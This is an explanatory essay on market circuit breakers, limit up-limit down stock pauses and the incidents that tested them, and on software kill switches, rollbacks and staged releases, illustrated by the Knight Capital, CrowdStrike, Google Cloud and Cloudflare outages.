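Before March 2020, S&P 500 futures could fall no more than 5 per cent overnight. They hit that limit before the halts of 9, 12 and 16 March, so investors couldn't tell from futures whether the stock market was about to open 6 per cent down or 10. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* reports that overnight prices of the futures and the fund tracking the index differed by more than 2 per cent that month. Optiver, a trading firm, has an interest in keeping futures open, but the working group shared its concern about missing prices.

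In October 2020, CME widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent, to match the stock market's first trigger. It also changed its rules so that futures reopen ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, which gives stock traders five minutes of futures prices to guide them before their own market reopens.

The exchanges also considered weakening the rule for the first 15 minutes of the day, for example by starting it at 9:45 or setting a higher trigger until then. They decided against it because important news could break just before the opening and investors had learned how the existing rule worked. The working group recommended making the rule permanent without changes and taking steps to reduce the number of trades reported after a halt begins.

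The data processors test the market-wide halt four times a year, and each exchange has to join at least two of the tests. Since 2018, the New York Stock Exchange has also required certain member firms to take part once a year. The working group's fourth recommendation was that every exchange adopt this requirement and have the firms confirm that they could, or had tried to, receive the halt and restart messages and send orders in their usual way afterwards.

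A test can expose problems with restarting trading that nobody would notice on an ordinary day. In 2019, while preparing to rehearse the morning after a 20 per cent fall, the exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening. They agreed to use their normal opening procedures and tested them together on Saturday 12 September 2020. BART can test its brakes with passengers on board, but needlessly halting all US share trading would be much more disruptive.

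### How a halt could bring itself about

The magnet effect is the hypothesis that traders rush to sell as a halt approaches, for fear of being unable to sell later, and so cause the halt. Traders can react to the setting of a market's trigger, whereas the setting of a railway's trigger has no effect on an earthquake.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show mathematically how this could happen without any panic or shortage of information. Their model covers a single trading day:

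1. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how much a stock will be worth at the end of the day. The optimists borrow to buy more of it.
2. While the market is open, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth.
3. If the price falls to a set threshold, trading stops for the rest of the day. An optimist still in debt could then lose everything without being able to sell, so optimists repay their loans before the market closes.
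4. The pessimists have to be willing to put all their own wealth into the stock, and they will do so only at their own lower valuation. That valuation becomes the closing price, however little of the wealth they own.
5. Investors foresee this. As the price nears the threshold, it moves towards the pessimists' valuation, and each piece of bad news pushes it down further than it otherwise would.
6. These larger movements make it more likely that the price reaches the threshold.

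If the optimists value the stock at *V*₁ and own a share *w* of the wealth, and the pessimists value it at *V*₂, the price in an open market is

price = 1 / (*w*/*V*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*V*₂)

If the valuations are $100 and $98 and the optimists own 90 per cent of the wealth, the price is about $99.80. A closure would lower it to $98, a drop of 1.8 per cent without any news. If the two groups were equally wealthy, the price would start at about $98.99 and drop by 1 per cent. The effect is larger when pessimists own less of the wealth, because the price starts further above their valuation.

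In Chen and colleagues' main example, the circuit breaker has a threshold of 5 per cent. Without it, the stock's daily volatility, the typical size of its movements, is about 3 per cent. With it, volatility at the threshold reaches 6 per cent if the price gets there a quarter of the way through the day, but 4.5 per cent if it gets there three-quarters of the way through, because the market would then be closed for less time. A tighter threshold narrows the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices but can make prices more volatile within that range. Regulators who set a threshold using data from a period without a circuit breaker would underestimate how often it would trigger.

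The model has limits that matter for the US rule. Its market stays closed until the end of the day, as after a fall of 20 per cent, rather than reopening after 15 minutes. The main result also depends on how prices can move. In a variant where prices move in small steps, optimists can safely keep some debt during a closure. The circuit breaker still raises volatility if optimists own 30 or 60 per cent of the wealth, but lowers it if they own 90 per cent, as in the main example. Because the model starts from a market that works perfectly, it measures the costs of a halt but leaves out the disorder that a halt is meant to prevent. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) find that circuit breakers can affect investors' overall welfare as well as prices.

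The four also tested the model on S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's article *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, published by the business school where Chen teaches. They measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As that distance shrank, trading volume rose, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate. This fits the model, but the market nears a trigger only after a large fall, and large falls bring volatility and heavy trading with or without a circuit breaker.

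### China's four-day experiment

In China, trading can be compared with and without a circuit breaker. The country's main share index, the CSI 300, fell 45 per cent between June and August 2015. From 1 January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the index, up or down, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5 per cent at 1:12 p.m. and trading was halted. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7 per cent. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. It had applied on four trading days and closed the market early on two of them.

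Jian, Zhu and colleagues examined second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures from 18 December 2015 to 7 January 2016 in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. As the index neared a trigger, sudden jumps, especially downward ones, became significantly more likely. Prices were no more likely to fall from one moment to the next, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. In a comparison period without the rule, the index also fell far enough to have caused a halt, but its distance from the would-be trigger had no significant effect on jumps.

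That comparison separates the effect of the rule from the effect of a large fall, so the Chinese evidence is stronger than the US futures data. Jian and colleagues also found that demand for immediate trades rose before a halt while the supply of orders to meet it did not, as would happen in a rush to sell. One of the four researchers worked at the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's research institute, so the finding that the rule did harm came partly from within the exchange. Still, only two of the four days included a halt, and both fell in the same week.

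*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* also finds that the halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. It stresses that individual investors dominate trading in China, so the result may not carry over to markets where institutions do most of the trading.

China's design resembled the one that had failed in the United States in 1997. The second trigger was only 2 percentage points beyond the first and ended trading for the day, so investors who came back after a 5 per cent fall had good reason to sell at once. The current US rule leaves 6 points between the first and second triggers, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

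### Did a magnet effect appear in March 2020?

The working group found no evidence that a nearby trigger pulls the market down to it. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 per cent, short of the 7 per cent trigger. On 16 March its loss peaked at 12.2 per cent after the halt, short of the 13 per cent trigger. These cases show that the market doesn't always fall to a nearby trigger, though the trigger might still have made a halt more likely. The falls of 9, 12 and 16 March had largely happened overnight, so the index had little time to approach the trigger during normal trading. The 18 March halt is the only one that followed a gradual fall during the day.

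*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global industry group, looked more closely at how people traded before the halts. It used detailed records of trades and quotes for companies near the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it. According to the federation's press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt rather than rush to sell. After the halts, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased. The results were similar for companies inside and outside the index. Because the halts stopped trading in both groups, this comparison shows that index membership made little difference, but it doesn't show what would have happened without a halt.

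*The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied nine halts in six countries that month and also found that most came after a period of lower trading volume and greater stability. Traders may have been waiting for the pause.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that the US halts raised volatility and widened the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after the market reopened. They also increased trading volume, particularly purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest, and the paper concludes that overall they helped to stabilise the market. This can be consistent with the working group's finding of calmer prices if the rise in volatility was brief. The paper uses a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. If volatility rose by 5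 points in the affected group and by 3 in the comparison group, the method would attribute 2 points to the halt. The method needs a good comparison group, but a halt that covers every US stock leaves few suitable candidates.

Chen was more sceptical. He told Vereckey that he saw no obvious sign the market was malfunctioning as it neared the trigger in March 2020, and that he thought it would probably have been fine without the halts.

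More recent falls have added little evidence. On 4 April 2025, during a sell-off over US tariffs, the S&P 500 closed almost 6 per cent lower without a trading halt. On the next trading day, Japan's exchange briefly halted trading in index futures.

### Choosing a better trigger

A fixed percentage threshold can be far above normal daily movements in one month and close to them the next. In the first three weeks of February 2020, the S&P 500 moved by an average of 0.7 per cent a day, so a 7 per cent fall would have been ten times the usual movement. Between 9 and 18 March, the index closed at least 5 per cent up or down on six of eight trading days. Chen recommends wider thresholds for markets that are normally more volatile, and would like regulators to look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone.

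*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering the halt at a set level of volatility, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. Investors would then not know of a fixed price at which trading would stop. But they would also find it harder to prepare for a halt, and the working group valued the present rule partly because it is simple and predictable.

Whether a halt helps also depends on why people are selling, according to *Circuit breakers and market runs*. A halt can prevent a needless run if people are selling only because they fear others will sell first, but it blocks worthwhile sales if they need cash immediately. The rule halts trading after a 7 per cent fall whatever the reason for the selling.

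## Halting single stocks and restarting them

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger the market-wide halt, but trading in one product, S&P 500 futures, paused automatically for five seconds just as prices began to recover.

### Five seconds in the futures market

That afternoon a fund manager's algorithm was executing an order to sell 75,000 futures contracts. By 2:45 p.m. it had sold about 35,000, worth roughly $1.9 billion, according to the US market regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC 2010, quoted in Mother Jones 2010). In the same minutes, sellers who wanted to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while buyers who wanted to keep their contracts bought only about 50,000.

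At 2:45:28 a CME program called Stop Logic paused trading in the contract. CME designed it to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices steadied and then rose.

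CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the rally. CME has an interest in saying so, but SEC (2010) slides presented that month also show the rebound starting at the pause. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so prices recovered because buyers came back, not because the original seller had stopped.

Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling after the futures had turned. Some sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", offers to buy for as little as a penny that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. The SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) report in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. After the close, the exchanges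 agreed to cancel all of these trades. If a share was priced at $40 at 2:40, a sale at $16 was cancelled but one at $16.50 was not.

### How limit up-limit down works

In June 2010 the exchanges began to pause a stock for five minutes if its price moved sharply within five minutes. Only a completed trade could trigger the pause, so a single mistaken trade could halt a stock, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Limit up-limit down, which replaced this rule from April 2013, blocks the extreme trade instead of reacting to it:

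1. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The central data processors update it only when the new average is at least 1 per cent away from the old one.
2. The band extends 5 per cent either side of the reference price for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 per cent for most other stocks. Stocks at $3 or less have wider bands.
3. A limit state begins when the lowest offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top.
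4. If traders don't fill or cancel all the orders at the edge of the band within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which applies to every market.
5. The stock reopens with an auction, in which the exchange matches the waiting orders at a single price. That price becomes the new reference price.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's stock with a reference price of $25.00. Its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. Suppose heavy selling brings the lowest offer down to $23.75 while the highest bid is $23.50. Nobody may trade at $23.50, because it is outside the band. Trading continues if buyers take every share on offer at $23.75 within 15 seconds; otherwise it pauses. If the auction then produces a price of $23.20, the new band runs from $22.04 to $24.36, so the stock can keep falling,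 but only after buyers have had five minutes to respond.

The rule limits the speed of a fall rather than its size. If a stock loses 1 per cent a minute, its five-minute average stays about 2.5 per cent above the current price. The price therefore remains inside a 5 per cent band, even though the stock loses about a tenth of its value in ten minutes. At 3 per cent a minute, the price would reach the edge of the band in less than two minutes.

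In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses a trading day. Nearly nine in ten limit states ended without a pause, so the 15-second wait filters out many brief shortages of orders. Moise and Flaherty found that after a pause, prices tended to return to the band that had applied before it, which suggests that many pauses also came from a temporary lack of buyers or sellers that outlasted the wait. They found no overall drop in cancelled trades compared with the 2010 rule, although their data couldn't separate clear mistakes from trades cancelled for other reasons.

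Pauses may also do harm after trading resumes. Hautsch and Horváth (2017), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, found that pauses break price trends and help the market find a price, but then increase volatility and widen the gap between bids and offers.

### 24 August 2015

The new rules had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, during a worldwide sell-off over China's economy. S&P 500 futures fell to their 5 per cent limit before the stock market opened and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) describes what followed, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces its summary.

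The New York Stock Exchange's partly manual opening was slow that day. The exchange had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86 per cent by 9:45. The index lagged, as it would in March 2020. It never showed a fall of more than 5.2 per cent, so it did not trigger the market-wide halt, although SPY, the largest fund that tracks it, fell 7.8 per cent.

The limit up-limit down mechanism paused trading 1,278 times on 24 August 2015. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like a company's, and 220 were in other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The affected products averaged about three pauses each, and about 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had none. Some reports wrongly attributed all 1,278 pauses to ETFs.

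Company shares could also fall a long way without a trading pause. Six of the 41 largest companies dropped more than 20 per cent below Friday's close soon after opening, but trading paused in only one of them. At the time, the price bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes and were measured from the opening price. A large company's stock that opened 12 per cent down could therefore fall to almost 21 per cent below Friday's close before it reached its limit.

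An ETF should trade close to the value of the shares it holds, but some fell far below it that morning. SPY and IVV both hold shares in the S&P 500 companies. SPY's lowest price corresponded to an index level of 1,829, and IVV's to 1,480, about 19 per cent lower.

### How a pause in one place disturbs prices elsewhere

Trading firms normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds. If the fund trades below that value, they buy it and sell those shares, or something that moves with them, such as futures. To do this they need to know what the holdings are worth and be able to make both trades. When a company's shares haven't opened or are paused, firms have to guess their value. When the fund itself pauses, a firm that has just bought it can't sell it. Firms protect themselves by bidding lower or withdrawing, and with fewer buyers the fund's price falls further.

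The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares SPY, IVV and a Vanguard fund, all of which track the S&P 500. SPY and the Vanguard fund avoided IVV's extreme price swings, but the gap between their bids and offers was about six times its usual width. Trading in IVV paused twice, and between the pauses its gap grew to more than 250 times the average. When trading in a fund pauses, trading in its options stops too. Even outside the pauses, options on the affected funds went longer without firm bids and offers than options on other funds.

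Missing share prices can't fully explain why some funds traded at deep discounts. All three funds held companies that opened late, yet two of them tracked the futures fairly closely. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, points to a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 and holds no shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The shares it held opened on time, but the fund traded at as deep a discount as IVV.

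The restart caused trouble of its own. NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists many of the funds, limited how far the price could move in a reopening auction. These limits left many orders unfilled, according to the SEC research quoted in The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Suppose a fund whose holdings are worth $95 pauses at $70, and both the auction limit and the band are 10 per cent:

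| Step | Highest price allowed |
|---|---|
| First reopening auction | $77.00 |
| Trading within the new band | $84.70, where the fund pauses again |
| Second reopening auction | $93.17 |
| Trading within the next band | $102.49, so the fund can reach $95 |

The second pause in this example interrupts a recovery. Nadig notes that 60 per cent of the day's pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports one view that five minutes could also be too short for the underlying market to settle, and that some thinly traded stocks and funds soon paused again.

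A pause that would be harmless for an isolated stock can spread disorder when other prices depend on that stock. The designer of such a stop has to consider who relies on the part that stops and whether the restart can return it to a sensible state in one step.

### What predicted the pauses

Two other SEC economists, Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, asked why some funds paused and others didn't. For each of 926 ETFs they compared trading volume in the first hour, and the number of shares on order in the first minute, with the four previous Mondays. They then ranked the funds and compared the top and bottom quarters:

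| Characteristic | Chance of a pause, top quarter against bottom quarter |
|---|---|
| Jump in trading volume | 7 times as high |
| Drop in waiting orders | 5 times as high |
| Correlation with the S&P 500 | 21 times as high |
| Usual turnover of the fund's shares | a third as high |

Funds that moved with the S&P 500 had larger jumps in volume and larger drops in waiting orders, probably because investors in a hurry to get out of US shares sold these funds first. But a fund's correlation with the index still predicted pauses after Gerig and Murphy allowed for both effects, so there was also some other cause, which they don't claim to know.

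Among 20 similar funds, the model perfectly separated those that paused from those that didn't, but a model with four variables can fit 20 cases closely by chance. The result for the full sample is stronger evidence.

A fund's size and usual trading volume in dollars made no consistent difference. The Cornerstone analysis, which counted shares instead of dollars and didn't adjust for other factors, found that 1 of the 48 most heavily traded funds in its sample paused, compared with 66 of the 287 least traded. On either account, a fund's normal condition is an incomplete guide to its behaviour in a crisis. For example, SPY and IVV could both appear to have ample waiting orders on an ordinary day.

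The study treats pauses as a sign of extreme price movements, so it explains why funds reached their limits. It doesn't measure how much the pauses themselves added to the damage.

### Changes to the restart

In 2016, regulators and exchanges changed how the first reference price is set for a stock that opens without a trade. The processors now use the previous day's close. Before the change, they used the midpoint between the first bid and the first offer, so a bid of $10 and an offer of $50 gave a reference price of $30, even if the stock had closed at $48 the day before.

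An amendment approved in January 2017 keeps a paused stock closed on all exchanges until its listing exchange reopens it. Under the accompanying reopening procedures, if the listing exchange still has too many unmatched orders, it extends the pause by five minutes and widens the permitted range of auction prices. In the example above, the stock would have one longer pause instead of reopening at $77 and then halting again. The drawback is that investors may have to wait longer to trade.

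The exchanges also stopped doubling the bands at the opening. That change took effect on 24 February 2020, just as the Covid sell-off began.

March 2020 was an imperfect test of these repairs, because market-wide halts interrupted trading on the worst days. Stocks opened much faster than in 2015. By Connault's count, 54 per cent of the index stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange had traded within about three seconds on 9 March, compared with 38 per cent after five minutes in 2015. The faster openings removed one cause of the 2015 trouble, but they don't show how well the new reopening auctions would have coped with a long morning of falling prices.

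The exchanges later studied trading in funds from late 2019 to mid-2021, including the Covid sell-off. Jarkowski (2023), in *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, reports on their behalf that in 2021 the less-traded funds, excluding those that use borrowing to magnify returns, were slightly less volatile than large companies' shares. Yet these funds have a 10 per cent band, compared with 5 per cent for the large companies. The exchanges had taken this split, without analysing it, from the rule they rushed out after the flash crash. They proposed a 5 per cent band for nearly all funds, but the committee's report for 2025 still lists the 10 per cent band.

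### January 2023: no opening auction

On 24 January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) traces the failure to maintenance the night before. Staff had switched on the backup trading system and meant to shut it down afterwards, but sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off. An automatic check at about 11 p.m. failed for two reasons, one of which was that the backup was still running. Staff knew of the other reason and marked the check as passed.

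During the night the backup published quotes with a price of zero for the 2,824 securities. The main system treated any stock with a published quote as having already had its auction. Staff found the backup running and shut it down at 1:48 a.m., then restarted the main system. But the restart loaded the same false record from another system, so at 9:30 the exchange went straight into ordinary trading.

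Orders meant only for the auction disappeared, and the first trades matched whatever orders remained. In some stocks, these trades were at prices far from those elsewhere, and the price bands were set around them. Trading in eighty-four stocks paused almost at once. The pause rule had worked correctly, but with a bad reference price. The reopening auctions then provided the price-setting step those stocks had missed.

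The pauses were also a useful warning, but staff misread them. They confirmed that quotes had reached the bands but did not ask why the bands were in the wrong place. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all systems were working, and it did not discover the missing auctions until about 10:09.

The exchange cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 stocks, according to Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023). At least 167 of those stocks therefore never paused, even though they traded at prices bad enough for the trades to be cancelled. No price band limited the first trades, and more went through before the processor sent the bands out. The exchange paid member firms over $5.77 million for their losses and later agreed to a $9 million penalty. It now checks that each auction has taken place, keeps its own record of auctions and requires a second person to approve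 any override of a failed check.

### June 2024: the wrong price bands

On 3 June 2024 the price bands themselves were wrong. The Consolidated Tape Association, which oversees the data processor for stocks listed in New York, said the problem lasted from 9:30 to 10:27 a.m. and might have come from new software (The Stack, 2024). The association fixed it by switching to a second data centre that still ran the old version.

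Counts of the stocks affected differ. *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024) reports about 40 mistaken halts, while FTF News (2024) gives 49 stocks as potentially affected. More than 70 stocks paused that day, according to American Banker's *Bank stocks among those that plunged 99% due to NYSE glitch*, but some of those pauses may have been justified, and the exchange had to work out which ones were.

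Berkshire Hathaway's A shares appeared to trade at $185.10, a fall of 99.97 per cent. The exchange halted them at 9:50 and reopened them at 11:35 at $648,000, according to *Berkshire Hathaway resumes trade after NYSE glitch showed shares down 99.97%*. The shares stayed closed for more than an hour after the bands were correct again. Wrong bands may not fully explain what happened. Joe Saluzzi, a trader quoted by Markets Media (2024), objected that trades at such low prices should first have used up all the orders at better prices.

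At 9 p.m. the exchange announced that it would cancel every Berkshire A trade at or below $603,718.30, according to Fortune (2024). A buyer at the false price had waited about 11 hours to learn whether the purchase stood. Cancelling can also leave half of a deal in place. If a firm buys a fund at $70 and sells the shares the fund holds for $95, and an exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm still owes the shares it sold and loses money if they rise. A firm that fears this has good reason not to buy in a crash, when buyers are most needed. CME asked in 2010 for uniform cancellation standards, set in advance, so that traders would know which trades they could keep. An exchange can't undo a mistaken halt as it can a trade, because investors can't get back the time when they were unable to trade.

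## Stopping and rolling back software

The data processor's operators corrected the wrong price bands of June 2024 by switching to a data centre that still ran the old software. This was a rollback, a return to the last working version of the software. A rollback is often the fastest repair because nobody has to understand the fault first, but it assumes that the old version is still safe to run. Engineers at the brokerage firm Knight Capital tried a rollback on 1 August 2012, but the old version was causing the problem.

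### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in the router. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

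In July 2012 Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched the old code on. Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers over several days, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. Installing the code in stages didn't really test it, because the New York Stock Exchange programme it was written for didn't begin until 1 August.

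From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million, according to an SEC press release (2013). The SEC's formal order reports 4 million completed trades, so the router may have sent more orders than that. In about 45 minutes, Knight bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of the fault.

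Engineers looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too, because the rollback had restored the old code and customers' orders still carried the setting that activated it. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the unwanted trades without anyone having to find the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

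Senior staff could see on the firm's risk monitor that a large position was building up in one account. The monitor raised no alarms, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also had no connection to order entry, so exceeding a limit didn't stop new orders.

The account's limit was $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic link could have stopped the router within about a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so a limit that low might sometimes have stopped trading needlessly. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router.

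### The market access rule and exchange kill switches

The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls designed to block certain orders before they reach the market. The controls must cover orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or duplication. The firm must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

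The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule. The firm agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because of leftover test data, and had fixed only the system involved.

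*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, recommends the SEC's order against Knight as a guide to what the rule covers, because the SEC had not issued formal guidance on the rule. The note lists the controls Knight lacked, including one that halts a system when the system's own behaviour becomes abnormal.

An exchange kill switch gives similar control from outside the firm. The firm or the exchange can activate it, and some switches activate automatically when the firm's exposure passes a preset limit. The exchange then rejects the firm's new orders and usually cancels those still waiting. This works even if the firm has lost control of its own software, but it can't reverse completed trades, and a switch at one exchange doesn't stop orders going to another. A kill switch also cuts off the firm's legitimate customers, so activating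 it needlessly does some harm.

### Releasing a change in stages

Software operators can also limit the damage by controlling how quickly a change spreads. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, sets out its practice in Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Together with the methods of other operators, it comes to these steps:

1. Before the release, the team chooses health signals, such as the share of requests that fail or the number of crashes, and sets a threshold for each.
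2. The team makes a canary release, giving the change to a small share of machines first. Cloudflare starts with its employees' traffic and then moves to free customers.
3. If the signals stay healthy for a set time, the deployment system gives the change to a larger group, then waits again.
4. If a signal crosses its threshold, the system restores the previous version automatically and can alert the team.
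5. A feature switch lets engineers install code without turning it on. They can then enable it for one region at a time, or turn it off without reinstalling anything. A kill switch does the second job in an emergency.
6. Rate limits cap how many machines or records a process can change in a given time.

The benefit of a canary release depends on how many machines have the fault and for how long:

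exposure = share of machines × minutes

If a canary release exposes 1 per cent of machines to a fault for 10 minutes, the total exposure is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If the same fault reaches every machine for 78 minutes, the exposure is 1 × 78 = 78. The fault therefore does about 1/780 as much harm in the canary release, provided that it harms each machine equally and that each machine recovers as soon as the operator withdraws the change.

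The canary group also has to be large enough for the fault to appear. If a fault crashes one machine in a hundred, a group of 80 machines has about a 45 per cent chance of showing no crashes (0.99⁸⁰). With 300 machines, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

Waiting between stages also delays urgent changes. Security companies want new defences to reach every customer before attackers do, so several of the operators below let some changes skip these steps.

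### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a configuration file that crashed Windows machines, and it withdrew the file at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

The file made the software compare 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it.

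CrowdStrike released its software in stages, starting with its own staff, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did neither for this kind of configuration file, which it used to respond quickly to new threats.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but crashed machines already had it on their disks. CrowdStrike's driver loads early when Windows starts, so a restarted machine could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file. *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, an anonymous teaching page, says outright that crashed machines could not receive the fix. According to the page, staff had to start a machine in safe mode, delete the file and restart, and many encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. This account of the repair fits CrowdStrike's technical description.

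More than 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The remaining 1 per cent is about the normal variation from week to week, so recovery took roughly ten days.

The exposure formula is misleading for a fault like this because withdrawing the file doesn't end the harm. If each machine that receives the file stays broken until someone repairs it, the number of machines matters far more than the 78 minutes. A canary release to 1 per cent of machines would then have reduced the harm about a hundredfold, not 780-fold. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

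### Faults that spread in seconds

Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies, released new code in stages and still had a worldwide outage. On 29 May 2025 it began adding a check to the program that approves requests to its services. The new code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the region-by-region release. On 12 June a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds, and the program crashed repeatedly wherever it read the policy. Google says in its full report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), that a feature switch would have let it catch the fault in testing.

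The code did have a kill switch, which Google calls a "red button". Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready to deploy after about 25 and finished deploying it within 40. Most of the delay therefore came after the diagnosis. Operators who want a switch to work at once have to install it everywhere beforehand and practise using it.

In one large region, restarting the program then overloaded the database it depended on. Suppose 10,000 copies of a program restart together and each sends a request to a database that can answer 500 requests a second. If all the requests arrive in the same second, 9,500 fail and have to be retried. Spreading them randomly over a minute reduces the load to about 167 a second, which the database can handle. Engineers usually spread requests with randomised exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random time before retrying and the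 range of possible waits grows after each failure.

Google's program had no such delay. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and the region took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. Google (2025), an earlier short report, gives three hours for the whole incident.

Cloudflare had a similar failure on 18 November. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces it to a change in database permissions that put duplicate entries in a file used to detect bots. Cloudflare sent a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes. The duplicates pushed the file over a built-in limit of 200 entries, and the software that carried customers' traffic failed when it read the file.

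Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. For a while, each five-minute refresh could produce either a good file or a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and a good file was not in place across the network until 14:30. Other services took until 17:06 to recover.

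### The kill switch that set off an outage

Cloudflare (2025) reports that a kill switch set off its outage of 5 December 2025. Engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch. That instruction reached the whole network within seconds.

Cloudflare had used the switch many times, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but other code then failed when it tried to read the rule's missing results. Websites that accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors. The switch had exposed a mistake that had been in the code for years.

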